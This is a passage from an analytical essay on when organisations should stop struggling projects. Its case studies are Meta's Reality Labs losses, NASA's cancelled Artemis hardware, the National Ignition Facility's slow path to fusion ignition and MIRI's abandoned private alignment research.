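The three withdrawals contrast with Arkes and Blumer's aircraft question, in which most readers chose to finish an aircraft that was 90% complete after a rival had launched a better one. GM named competition among its reasons for stopping, and Apple gave up a car that would have entered a crowded market. But neither company's project was 90% complete, and both companies had spent billions before stopping. The comparison also leaves out any company that kept a weak programme going in secret.

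Each withdrawal also helped the companies that remained. When Argo and Cruise closed, Waymo lost two competitors for passengers, engineers and investors, and part of its $126 billion valuation probably reflects their absence. If Cruise had continued, it and Waymo might have charged lower fares and spent more to compete in each city, so GM probably gave up less by closing Cruise than Waymo's valuation suggests.

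## Leaders who stay and leaders who change: Meta's Reality Labs and NASA's Artemis hardware

Apple's car project had at least four leaders before it ended. Reality Labs, the division of Meta that makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, has answered to Mark Zuckerberg throughout, and the other shareholders can't remove him. It lost nearly $88 billion between late 2020 and mid-2026. NASA stopped work on four parts of its Artemis Moon programme in early 2026, within months of getting a new administrator.

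In experiments, people are often slower to give up a failing project if they chose it themselves, so a new leader should find it easier to stop one. Both cases fit that prediction, but each also has other explanations.

### A founder with most of the votes

Zuckerberg owns about 13.4% of Meta but holds 60.6% of the votes (Gerut, 2026, *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*). Most of his shares carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. He can elect the whole board even if every other shareholder votes against him. His share of the votes has grown from 53.7% in 2013, partly because Meta bought back ordinary shares.

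In October 2026 Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares, which it can issue to pay staff and raise money for artificial intelligence without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. A committee of independent directors had negotiated the plan with him for months and at one point discussed resigning. The agreement commits Zuckerberg, with some exceptions, to stay for eight years in California or wherever Meta has its headquarters, according to *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026). The directors had called it "crucial" that he work closely with Meta's managers, so they might have kept him even if they had been free to replace him.

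Zuckerberg also pays for his mistakes in a way a hired manager does not. His 13.4% share of an $88 billion loss is almost $12 billion before tax. This gives him a strong financial reason to stop a project he believes is failing, but nobody can make him stop while he still believes in it.

### The new name and the request for a cap

On October 28, 2021, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would become Meta (Quinn, 2023, *Meta Says It Lost Nearly $14B on VR Project Last Year*). By naming the company after the metaverse, a shared virtual world where people would work and play, he staked his reputation on the project more publicly than most champions do.

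Fortune (2023) reported the division's operating losses for 2021 and 2022, and Meta (2026) gave those for 2024 and 2025 in its annual results:

| Period | Operating loss ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10.2 | 2.3 |
| 2022 | 13.7 | 2.2 |
| 2023 | 16.1 | 1.9 |
| 2024 | 17.7 | 2.1 |
| 2025 | 19.2 | 2.2 |
| January–September 2026 | 12.8 | 1.3 |

The usual total for Reality Labs' losses starts in the last quarter of 2020 because Meta's quarterly figures for the division start then. Meta's annual accounts show about $9 billion more in losses for 2019 and the first nine months of 2020.

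In October 2022, Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital owned Meta shares, published an open letter called *Time to Get Fit*. He asked Meta to limit its metaverse investment to $5 billion a year, cut its staff costs by at least 20% and spend less on equipment and buildings. He feared that the metaverse would eventually cost more than $100 billion with no clear result.

Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value that year, and in November Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs across the company. He did not accept the cap. "Our priorities haven't changed since last year," he told investors in February 2023. Forkast reported that Susan Li, the finance chief, expected Reality Labs to lose more in 2023 and said Meta would keep investing because of the long-term opportunities.

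If Meta had held the division's losses to $5 billion a year from the start of 2023, it would have lost about $19 billion by September 2026 instead of $66 billion. Such a cap is not a kill criterion, because it does not depend on results. It would have limited the cost of finding out whether people wanted the metaverse, though it might also have delayed the glasses that Meta now hopes to sell. Gerstner had no power to impose the cap, and shareholders who disagreed with Zuckerberg's answer had no recourse except to sell their shares.

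### From virtual worlds to smart glasses

Zuckerberg once said the metaverse could be worth trillions of dollars by 2030, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026). In early 2026 Meta cut hundreds of jobs at Reality Labs and put its main virtual world, Horizon Worlds, into maintenance mode. In October he said Meta would release new VR devices only when it had "major breakthroughs", according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). Its next VR device, a pair of glasses costing about $1,300, is due in spring 2027.

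Meta has turned instead to smart glasses that have a camera and an AI assistant and that people can wear all day. This is retargeting, although Meta had already begun selling glasses with Ray-Ban in September 2021, a month before it changed its name. Meta reports a single loss for headsets, glasses and software, so outsiders can't tell how much it spent on virtual worlds.

Zuckerberg describes the two products as parts of one plan. He said in October that VR technology was the first step towards everyday glasses that mix digital images with the real world, according to IT之家's *Meta CEO扎克伯格：长期烧钱的Muse和Reality Labs终于盈利在望* (2026), a Chinese report on his call with investors. Lenses, displays and sensors developed for headsets may well make the glasses cheaper to finish. But a project's champion also has a reason to present an abandoned target as a step towards the next one.

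Meta retreated from virtual worlds as it found another use for its money. In 2025 it had $43.6 billion in free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, and spent $26 billion buying back its own shares. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $34.9 billion on data centres and other capital projects, and free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion. That quarter Meta said it would move investment from Reality Labs to AI (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). In the formula for finishing or stopping, A, the gain available elsewhere, had risen. Zuckerberg could also cut Reality Labs without admitting that the metaverse had been a mistake, because he championed the AI programme too.

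Meta expects Reality Labs to lose $18–19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. If the 2026 forecast is right, the division will lose $5–6 billion in the last quarter, bringing its total losses since late 2020 to about $97–98 billion. At that rate the total will pass $100 billion early in 2027. The loss expected for 2027, though smaller than that for 2026, is still larger than the loss in 2022, when Gerstner asked for a cap. Meta has not published a target that the glasses must meet by a set date.

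### Whether the glasses can repay the money

The investment research firm Morningstar calls Reality Labs a "misallocation of capital". The division's revenue was no higher in 2025 than in 2021, while its annual loss almost doubled. In 2025 it lost $8.70 for every dollar of sales, and its total loss equalled almost a fifth of the profit from Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other apps. Revenue fell by 6% in the third quarter of 2026 because Meta sold fewer Quest headsets. Morningstar says the experience with Reality Labs has made investors doubt Meta's spending on AI. A leader who persists too long may therefore find it harder to raise money for a better idea.

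The case for continuing depends on the glasses. Meta hopes they will eventually replace the smartphone, according to Social Media Today. Its own device would free Meta from rules set by Apple and Google, whose phones carry its apps. In early 2022 Meta expected Apple's new privacy settings to cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year. Zuckerberg also expects AI to make the glasses more useful and to move the division towards profit from 2027. But many people object to glasses that can film them, and Apple has reportedly delayed its own pair because of such concerns.

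A rough calculation shows how much profit the glasses would have to make to cover Reality Labs' future losses. If the division loses $15 billion in 2027 and the loss shrinks by $3 billion a year to $3 billion in 2031, those losses are worth about $36 billion today at a discount rate of 10%. A steady profit of about $5.8 billion a year from 2032 onwards would cover them. If the chance of success is one in three, the profit in the successful case has to be about $17.5 billion a year, or a sixth of what Meta's apps earned in 2025.

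Even if success were certain, Reality Labs would have to earn about $22 billion a year to also repay the $98 billion lost by the end of 2026, not counting interest on those losses. That figure is the right one for judging Zuckerberg's record, but the lower figures, which exclude past losses, matter for the decision in 2027.

The cost of closing Reality Labs is unlikely to change the answer. Meta (2026) recorded $1.18 billion in severance costs for a company-wide cut of about 8,000 jobs in May, or roughly $150,000 a person. At that rate, dismissing 10,000 people would cost $1.5 billion, about what Reality Labs loses in a month. Leases and supplier contracts would add to this, but Meta has no equivalent of the Concorde treaty.

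### Four pieces of Moon hardware

NASA's Artemis programme aims to return astronauts to the Moon. In early 2026 the agency ordered contractors to stop work on four of its systems:

- The Exploration Upper Stage, made by Boeing, would have let the Space Launch System rocket carry more.
- The Universal Stage Adapter, made by Dynetics, would have joined that stage to the crew capsule and held cargo.
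- Mobile Launcher 2, made by Bechtel, was the platform and tower for launching the larger rocket.
- The Habitation and Logistics Outpost (HALO), made by Northrop Grumman, was a living module for Gateway, a planned space station in orbit around the Moon.

This was development work, with much less technical uncertainty than a moonshot. Engineers have built upper stages, launch towers and space station modules for decades, so nobody doubted that these could be built. The open questions were their cost, their schedule and whether NASA still needed them.

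Their combined contract value had grown from nearly $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026), a memorandum by the agency's internal watchdog. It also projected what would have happened if work had continued:

| System | First contract value | Value when stopped | Projected final cost | First delivery date | Projected delivery |
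|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper stage | $962 million | Almost $2 billion | $3.7 billion | March 2021 | November 2028 |
| Stage adapter | $131 million | $353 million | $497 million | August 2021 | May 2030 |
| Second launcher | $383 million | Almost $1.6 billion | $2 billion | March 2023 | December 2026 |
| HALO | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion | No projection | May 2025 | July 2031 |

The contractors caused part of the cost growth. Bechtel underestimated how complex the launcher would be, and its contract required NASA to pay the extra costs. In 2025, a subcontractor found corrosion throughout HALO's main structure.

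NASA caused much of the rest. It ordered the launcher before Boeing had settled the design of the upper stage the launcher was meant to serve. NASA's changes added $203 million to the adapter contract, while Dynetics' overruns added $62 million.

NASA also worked to dates that its own analysts considered nearly impossible to meet. Its contract for the HALO module set a target of November 2024 for launch readiness, although several analyses put the chance of that below 1%. Two years later an independent review board put the chance of meeting a later date, October 2025, at zero. The board warned that unrealistic schedules might be leading engineers to make poor decisions.

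### Who cancelled the hardware, and why

Jared Isaacman became NASA's administrator in December 2025 and had signed none of these contracts. In February 2026 NASA said it would keep using the existing version of its rocket, which does not need the new stage, adapter or launcher. In March he announced that NASA would build a base on the Moon instead of the Gateway station. NASA wants to land a crew in 2028 and then once a year, and he said the cancelled systems were not essential for landing, according to Ars Technica's *13 years and $500 million for a stage adapter?* (2026).

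Both the overruns and a change of plan led NASA to stop. Under the new plan, even hardware delivered on time would have lost most of its purpose. In its reply to the Inspector General, NASA said the cost growth and delays reinforced its reasons for the change.

Isaacman's influence is also hard to separate from the President's, who had ordered a new space policy. The White House had proposed cancelling Gateway in its May 2025 budget request, seven months before Isaacman took office, and Congress had responded by voting more money for the station. Congress had also directed NASA to design the upper stage in 2015. The programme's most powerful supporters were thus outside the agency and had not changed their minds when NASA's leadership changed.

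The Inspector General had criticised HALO in 2020, the launcher in 2022 and 2024, and the upper stage in 2024. Earlier administrators knew about these problems and continued the work. This is some evidence that new leadership mattered, since the overruns alone had not stopped it.

### Was NASA throwing away nearly finished hardware?

Some people, mostly from the contractors involved, complained that NASA was abandoning almost finished hardware. The objection is strongest for the launcher. According to federal records cited in RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026), NASA still had $100 million to pay Bechtel, so it had presumably paid about $1.5 billion of a projected $2 billion.

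But the launcher was useless without the upper stage, and the upper stage needed the adapter to carry a crew. Bechtel would have delivered the launcher in December 2026, more than three years before the adapter was ready, according to the Inspector General's projections. Finishing all three would have cost about $2.2 billion more than their contract values. The fair comparison is between that sum and the value of a larger rocket, not the launcher alone.

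The projections are uncertain. The Inspector General based them on past cost growth and contractors' schedules, without interviewing NASA officials. In 2024 the office projected that the launcher could cost as much as $2.5 billion and arrive in August 2027, a forecast that now looks too pessimistic. Even at the contractors' own latest estimates, however, Boeing's upper stage would have cost $2.9 billion.

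NASA can salvage some of the hardware. Workers have begun removing parts from the second launcher as spares for the first, and in April NASA was still studying whether HALO could serve on the Moon's surface. The spare parts count in favour of stopping, because NASA could not have taken them from a launcher it meant to use.

NASA's case is weakest on its alternative, the Moon base. Isaacman said in March that the base would cost about $20 billion over seven years, but NASA has given no total cost for the wider programme, according to Columbia Gorge News. NASA also plans to use more fixed-price contracts, under which the contractor pays for overruns. HALO had a fixed-price contract from 2021 until 2024, when NASA dropped that arrangement because it was hard to administer for a project still in development. If the base has the same overruns as the hardware it replaces, the savings could disappear.

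### Field studies of new leaders

Single cases can't show whether a new leader causes a project to stop. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks over nine years. When a bank expects a borrower to default, it sets money aside, and if the borrower doesn't pay, it writes off the loan. Both steps reduce the bank's reported profit, so executives who approved the loan have a reason to delay them. The study found that banks set aside more money and wrote off more bad loans after senior executives left.

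Michael Weisbach (1995) found in *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions* that around the time companies changed their chief executive, they became more likely to sell acquisitions at a loss, or to sell ones that the press considered unprofitable. Selling a business is closer to ending a project than writing off a loan is, but a cancelled research programme rarely continues under a new owner, as a sold business does.

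Such sales are common under any leader. Kaplan and Weisbach (1992) studied 271 large acquisitions completed between 1971 and 1982 and found that the buyers had sold almost 44% of them by the end of 1989. Kaplan and Weisbach judged only 34% to 50% of the sales they could classify to be failures, so selling a business is not in itself an admission that buying it was a mistake.

A change of leader may also be a result of failure. Boards dismiss executives whose projects are doing badly, and those projects are the ones most likely to end anyway. Suppose that 100 companies each run one large project, and 20 of the projects are failing. Boards replace the leaders of 12 failing projects and 8 sound ones. Suppose also that companies stop half of all failing projects and 5% of sound ones, no matter who is in charge:

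| | Failing projects | Sound projects | Expected stops | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New leader | 12 | 8 | 6 + 0.4 = 6.4 | 32% |
| Same leader | 8 | 72 | 4 + 3.6 = 7.6 | 9.5% |

Companies with new leaders stop more than three times as large a share of their projects as companies that keep their leaders, although the new leaders have no effect on that share.

An executive who retires at the normal age has probably not been dismissed for a failing project. Weisbach found the same pattern after retirements, which makes it more likely that new leaders themselves caused some of the sales. The experiment in which a new decision maker reduced executives' commitment to failing products also supports this, because the researchers chose who made the decision.

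### When a new leader stops too much

Neither field study shows that the new leaders were right. A new bank executive has a reason to write off loans that are still worth something, because he or she can blame a large first-year loss on a predecessor and report better profits later if some of the borrowers pay. Similarly, a research director who inherits a programme gets little credit if it succeeds and may be blamed if it fails. A director who expects to stay for five years gains nothing personally from a breakthrough in the eighth.

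New leaders may also lack knowledge their predecessors had. If several leaders in a row each cancel the last one's work, no project that takes longer than a leader's term will finish. Changing plans can also cause the overruns that later justify cancellation. The Inspector General lists changing mission plans among the causes of the upper stage's rising cost, and NASA changed its plans again in 2026.

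An organisation can get a fresh judgement without replacing the leader, as Eli Lilly did when it gave a doubtful drug to a separate unit for testing. The reviewers must have access to the people who know the project but no stake in whether it continues. At NASA, an administrator or Congress can act on what such reviewers find. Meta's directors could ask for a similar review of Reality Labs, but Zuckerberg could replace them if he rejected its conclusions.

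## The National Ignition Facility, which missed its deadline and later succeeded

Outside scientists repeatedly reviewed the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a stadium-sized laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. When NIF missed its deadline in 2012, they could not say whether it would ever reach its target. The US government kept the experiments going at a slower pace, and NIF reached the target ten years later.

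### The target

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. NIF's fuel is deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, frozen inside a peppercorn-sized capsule in a small gold cylinder. 192 laser beams heat the inside of the cylinder, which gives off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of the capsule, and the recoil drives the rest inwards.

If the capsule implodes fast enough and stays round, nuclei at its centre begin to fuse. These fusion reactions release helium nuclei, or alpha particles, which heat the surrounding fuel so that it fuses too. Ignition depends on this alpha heating. In *The long road to ignition* (Harris, 2017), Mark Herrmann, then NIF's director, compared the task to squeezing a soccer ball down to the size of a pea. Uneven pressure squeezes the capsule into a shape more like a bean.

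The programme counted a shot as ignition if fusion released at least as much energy as the laser light delivered, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2010), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office. This definition excludes the much larger amount of electricity the laser uses.

### Overruns and the 2012 deadline

NIF belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. The early estimates come from GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000):

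| Date of estimate | Total cost ($ billion) | Completion | Ignition expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2.07 | 2002 | 2003 |
| 2000, Department of Energy | 3.26 | 2008 | 2010 |
| 2000, GAO | 3.89 | 2008 | 2010 |
| Outcome | 3.5 | 2009 | Reached in 2022 |

GAO's estimate in 2000 was higher than the department's because it included $627 million of supporting work, mostly on the fuel targets. The auditors blamed the overrun on an inadequate budget, an inexperienced project manager and weak oversight. Livermore's laser director had assured Congress that NIF was on schedule while receiving briefings on its serious problems.

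In September 1999 a congressional committee told the Department of Energy to produce either a new cost and schedule by June 2000 or a plan for ending the project. The department produced "interim" figures and no termination plan, and construction continued. The department could have met the committee's deadline by submitting a document, without making any progress on the laser.

In 2005 NNSA set up the National Ignition Campaign to prepare for and attempt ignition. Its budget grew from $1.6 billion to more than $2 billion, and its end date slipped by a year to September 30, 2012. JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the government, warned in 2005 and again in 2009 that ignition in 2010 was unlikely. By the final deadline the laser had cost taxpayers more than $5 billion, according to *So Far Unfruitful, Fusion Project Faces a Frugal Congress* (Broad, 2012).

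### What reviewers knew in 2012

The laser itself worked very well. The trouble was that computer models had predicted ignition, or at least strong alpha heating, and the capsules had produced neither. Crandall (2012), in *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign*, summarised the views of outside experts who met that May. The measurements then stood as follows:

- Areal density, a measure of how much fuel an escaping particle must cross, had reached 85% of the level needed.
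- Pressure in the fuel was between a third and a half of the level needed.
- The capsule had to implode at 370 kilometres per second, but above 300 its outer material mixed into the fuel and reduced the yield.
- A combined score, based on energy yield and areal density, was at 10% of the level for a one-megajoule yield.

The reviewers thought ignition by the end of the year was very unlikely. Several were optimistic about the next few years, while others questioned whether NIF had enough energy to ignite a capsule. They agreed that without substantial progress by December, the programme should shift to finding out why its models were wrong. This was close to a kill criterion for the campaign, but not for the goal of ignition.

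Nuclear News (2013) reported that a final review that December found too many uncertainties to predict success or failure. The team had met or nearly met each of four requirements for the implosion, but ignition required all four in the same shot. A National Academies committee thought the missed deadline did not reduce the long-term prospects of this kind of fusion.

Stephen Bodner, who had run a rival laser programme at the Naval Research Laboratory, told Broad that funding NIF at the current level made no sense. He had predicted in 1995 that instabilities would prevent the symmetrical implosions NIF needed.

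### What the government cut

NNSA let the campaign end on its deadline. Ignition experiments had taken about 80% of NIF's time for two years, according to Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition* (2012). *Report defines new path for NIF* (2012) describes a plan for 2013 that gave ignition 40% of the shots and weapons research half. NNSA also asked for $84 million a year for ignition instead of $109 million. It set a new three-year deadline, this time for finding out whether ignition was possible.

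Livermore also ended LIFE (Laser Inertial Fusion Energy), a programme to design power plants based on NIF, in 2013. LIFE's planners had wanted a demonstration reactor in the 2020s and a commercial one in the 2030s, a schedule that depended on early success at NIF.

### How the measurements improved

The team stopped aiming directly for ignition and worked on the causes of failure one at a time. It first put more energy into the start of the laser pulse, which made the implosion more stable but the fuel harder to compress. In late 2013 a shot released 14 kilojoules, about half of it from alpha heating, according to Physics Today's *NIF quest hobbled from the start* (2016).

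Better implosions exposed smaller faults. The thin membrane that held the capsule in place exploded under the X-rays and disturbed the capsule. The tube for filling the capsule also disturbed it, though the tube was only a hundredth of a millimetre wide. Omar Hurricane, the programme's chief scientist, told Harris that seeing problems he might be able to fix gave him hope. He thought it would be much worse to fail without seeing anything wrong.

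NNSA was still doubtful in 2016, writing that the question was "if" NIF could reach ignition in its current form, "not when", according to Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016). It considered ignition unlikely within two years and uncertain within five, and gave itself until 2020 to find out whether NIF could do it. Bodner said the report confirmed his prediction.

One reason for doubt was that in 2017 the pressure in the best shots was still only within a factor of two of what was needed, little better than in 2012, although the energy yield had risen several times over. The team later switched from plastic capsules to larger diamond ones, put less gas in the cylinder and used a much thinner filling tube.

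| Date | Fusion energy released (kilojoules) | Share of laser energy |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, best shots to date | About 2 | 0.1% |
| Late 2013 | 14 | 0.8% |
| January 2018 | 55 | 3% |
| February 2021 | 170 | 9% |
| August 2021 | About 1,350 | 70% |
| December 2022 | 3,150 | 154% |
| April 2025 | 8,600 | 413% |

On August 8, 2021, the fuel heated itself faster than it lost heat, which is how physicists usually define ignition. The shot released less energy than the laser delivered. When the team repeated it that autumn, the best attempt released about half as much energy as the August shot, partly because of tiny flaws in the capsules. The team then used a thicker capsule and about 8% more laser energy. On December 5, 2022, the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and fusion released 3.15, which met the original target.

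The laser draws about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot. The December 2022 shot produced fusion energy equal to about 1% of that, and the 8.6-megajoule shot of April 2025 less than 3%. NIF fired only 417 shots in fiscal year 2016, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility*, whereas LIFE's design needed more than ten a second. Ending LIFE therefore still looks right, because a demonstration reactor in the 2020s would have been far from achievable even if NIF had ignited on time.

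### The value of NIF without ignition

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992. NIF lets scientists expose materials to some of the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion, and they use the results to check the computer models that predict whether ageing weapons still work. In 2010 GAO reported that most of the weapons experiments planned for the next two years did not need ignition, though officials said only ignition could settle some important questions.

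By 2000, GAO was already describing weapons research as NIF's primary mission, and the department planned to use about 85% of the experiments for weapons physics. But the facility's name and the publicity about star power had encouraged people to judge it by ignition. When the campaign failed and NNSA's Donald Cook said that "ignition was never the endgame", it sounded as if he was changing the goal afterwards. Stephen Dean, who ran a group promoting fusion power, complained in 2016 that officials did not want "to be held to ignition".

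Experts disagreed about how much the weapons research was worth. Bodner argued that conditions in NIF differ too much from those in a weapon for the results to be useful. David Crandall replied that the experiments had produced important data on plutonium, and that the failed predictions had taught weapons scientists to trust their models less. Neither was neutral, since Bodner favoured a different type of laser and Crandall had helped oversee NIF for NNSA.

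A secondary benefit can justify continuing a project only if it is worth the cost of obtaining it. NIF cost about $290 million a year to run, in addition to the $84 million requested for ignition. If weapons research was worth the running cost, the government would have kept the laser open anyway, and the decision about ignition concerned only the $84 million.

The breakthrough model gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose ignition was worth $5 billion and, if reachable, had about a 10% chance of success each year. If the whole facility's $374 million a year counted as the cost of ignition, continuing would require at least a 75% chance that ignition was reachable. If only ignition's own $84 million counted, 17% would be enough. The 17% threshold is too low, because weapons scientists were waiting for time on the laser. Adding 40% of the facility's other costs, to match ignition's share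 of the shots, raises its yearly cost to $200 million and the threshold to 40%.

Secondary benefits can also keep a programme running indefinitely, because its managers can always point to a purpose it still serves. A funder can guard against this by asking whether it would pay the running costs if it knew the main target was impossible. Congress probably would have paid them for NIF. When the Trump administration proposed a 12% cut to the wider laser and pulsed-power fusion programme for 2020, Congress raised the programme's budget to $565 million, according to Laser Focus World's *Congress boosts inertial-confinement fusion budget; review results expected by end of FY20* (2020).

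### Whether continuing was right in 2012

On the evidence available in 2012, NNSA was right to continue the ignition experiments at a slower pace. The laser worked, and the campaign's own measure of progress toward ignition had improved about a hundredfold, with another tenfold improvement needed. The team had carried out only 37 implosions with frozen fuel and had specific faults to investigate. The laser was also likely to stay open for weapons research.

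The case for continuing the campaign unchanged was much weaker. Its schedule relied on models that had proved wrong, so further attempts would have been partly guesswork. The reviewers also could not rule out that NIF was too small. If the government had funded NIF only for ignition, closing it in 2012 would have been defensible, even though we now know it would have been a loss. In the earlier worked example, one in five programmes that stopped on the right date would eventually have succeeded if they had continued.

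### Outcome bias and survivorship

The success of 2022 does not prove that NNSA decided well in 2012. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. If NNSA had ended the ignition experiments in 2020, when its deadline for judging NIF arrived, the 2012 decision would now look like the start of eight wasted years, even though the evidence behind it would have been the same.

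A single outcome is still some evidence of how often late programmes like NIF succeed. Suppose we think success rates of 10% and 50% are equally likely. If we pick one of these programmes at random and it succeeds, the odds become five to one in favour of the 50% rate.

But NIF, like Waymo, is famous partly because it succeeded, so relying on it risks survivorship bias, the error of looking only at cases that lasted or won. If there were 20 such programmes, the probability that at least one would succeed is 88% at the lower rate and almost 100% at the higher one. Hearing about one success would therefore barely change the odds in favour of the higher rate, from even to about 1.1 to 1.

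Livermore also had less famous fusion projects. Its Nova laser, completed in 1984, was also meant to reach ignition and never did, though its results helped scientists design NIF. The laboratory spent another $372 million on the Mirror Fusion Test Facility, which was designed to confine the fuel with magnets. The government mothballed it in 1986, the day after it was completed, so nobody found out how well it would have worked.

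NIF's success shows that its laser could achieve ignition, and that six years before a team reaches a target, informed people can still doubt that it is achievable. It does not settle whether most late programmes deserve more time or whether ignition was worth what it cost.

### Progress as evidence that a target is reachable

In the simple breakthrough model, a year without success always lowers the chance that the target is reachable. Good interim measurements can make that year more informative. Suppose that a year's work improves the key measurement 80% of the time if the target is reachable and 40% of the time if it is not. An improvement then doubles the odds that the target is reachable, while a year without one divides them by three. If the chance starts at 30%, three years of improvement raise it to 77%, and three years without any lower it to less than 2%.

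A missed date alone is much weaker evidence that a project is failing, because the schedule may have been unrealistic. NIF's first date for ignition was 2003, six years before the laser was finished. A programme that is late may need a new schedule if its measurements are still improving. It needs a new approach, or needs to be ended, if they have not improved for several years and nobody can identify a fault to fix.

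Progress has to be measured on the hardest part of the problem. By 2012 NIF's laser had exceeded its design energy, and the number of shots more than doubled between 2014 and 2016, but neither showed that a capsule would ignite. In Astro Teller's terms, the laser had become the pedestal, the easier part of the project, and the capsule was the monkey, the hard part. Energy yield and fuel pressure were better evidence, although they gave conflicting results for several years.

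Progress can also stop at a limit below the target. The reviewers who thought NIF might be too small feared this, and several years of rising yields could not rule it out. A team should therefore try to estimate that limit as well as the trend.

Even a good measurement can be hard to extrapolate. In early 2018 the record was 55 kilojoules, and ignition needed about 2,000. If the yield kept rising by the same amount each year as it had since 2012, ignition was almost two centuries away. If it kept rising by the same percentage, ignition would come in about 2024, or in about 2029 if the calculation started from the 14-kilojoule shot of 2013. The percentage forecasts were closer because alpha heating speeds up fusion, which produces more alpha heating, so a small improvement in the implosion can greatly increase the energy released. The record rose eightfold between February and August 2021.

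## Two AI safety research programmes cut back by the people who ran them

Supporters and critics of NIF could both judge its progress by the energy reading from each shot. AI safety research, which tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, often has no such measurement. It may also have no product, price or deadline, so the main evidence that a programme is failing can be the researchers' own judgement.

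The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, gave up on its main research after nearly four years because its leaders had lost hope in it. A team at Google DeepMind cut back its work on a popular way of studying AI models after a simpler method beat it in a practical test.

### MIRI's private research

Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. He had decided by about 2003 that this assumption was wrong, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* by MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024). MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of making such an AI pursue the aims its makers intend.

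In 2017, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) came to think that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) might arrive sooner than they had expected. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* announced exploratory research that would stay private until at least late that year. MIRI planned to decide in the autumn how much effort to put into this research.

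The fullest public account is Nate Soares's *2018 Update* (2018). Soares was MIRI's executive director and one of three people whose ideas had started the work. Developers train most modern AI by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, and the resulting networks are hard to understand. MIRI wanted an entirely different foundation for AI that would be transparent from the start. It did not try to match the speed or efficiency of existing methods.

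Soares judged progress by "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but need not confuse a student today. He admitted that the evidence for such progress was mostly abstract argument, with little to demonstrate. He also wrote that MIRI had models of which short-term feats would indicate progress, but he did not list the feats.

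By then MIRI kept most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares feared that insights into alignment might also help others build more powerful AI, and he found that researchers thought more freely when they did not expect to publish. He predicted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism.

MIRI's public statements followed this course:

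| Date | Its view of the research | Size of the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Very preliminary | Budget of $2.1–2.5 million |
| November 2018 | Promising, and unlikely to die soon | Recruiting engineers |
| December 2019 | Slower than expected, but steady | About $6 million a year, with 20 researchers by February |
| December 2020 | "Largely failed" | More than $7.4 million a year |

In December 2019, MIRI (2019) told donors that Soares expected exciting results "reasonably soon". MIRI planned to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether the team had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

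### Stopping because progress was too slow

Soares's main reason was speed. He thought alignment research had to succeed before somebody built artificial general intelligence, so a programme could make steady progress and still fail. For example, a team that makes one advance a year will finish too late if its theory needs twenty advances and it has only fifteen years, even though it can show progress at every annual review.

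Soares had helped start the research and championed it in public, yet he gave it up only a year after predicting results. The decision's weakness is that it relied on the same leaders' confidence as the earlier decision to expand. MIRI published no failed experiment or missed target to explain the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether its leaders were too optimistic in 2019 or too pessimistic in 2020.

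Each year MIRI forecast its progress in several areas of theory on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and later scored the outcome. Some forecasts in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) were clearly wrong. For work on making AI tolerate its designers' errors, MIRI predicted a 3 in 2015 and 2016 and scored a 1 each time. For work on how an AI can reason about a smarter successor, it predicted a 1 in 2016 and 2017 and scored a 4 both times. But MIRI left out research it did not expect to publish soon, so it could not use the forecasts to spot problems in the private programme.

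### Whether secrecy delayed outside criticism

According to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020), MIRI raised $601,120 in its 2019 fundraiser against a goal of $1 million. Several donors said they disagreed with its secrecy or could not judge its work without more published research. The review also lists low cryptocurrency prices and changes in tax law among the causes. The shortfall put little pressure on MIRI because the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million in 2020.

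A later MIRI project gives more direct evidence. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa recalls that he would have left the project earlier if he had heard an outside researcher's criticisms sooner. He also thinks his team had too little evidence that sharing its ideas would be dangerous. In the comments, a team member very roughly estimates a 2.5% to 7.5% chance that sharing them would have sped up the development of powerful AI. Soares replies that his confidentiality agreement was with the team's leader, who could use his own judgement about what to share.

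This is one person's experience of a different project, and publishing might not have brought useful criticism of the 2017 research. Soares wrote in 2018 that readers of MIRI's published papers often deeply misunderstood the reasons for the work. MIRI could still have shown the research in confidence to one or two sceptical experts, which would have taken little effort.

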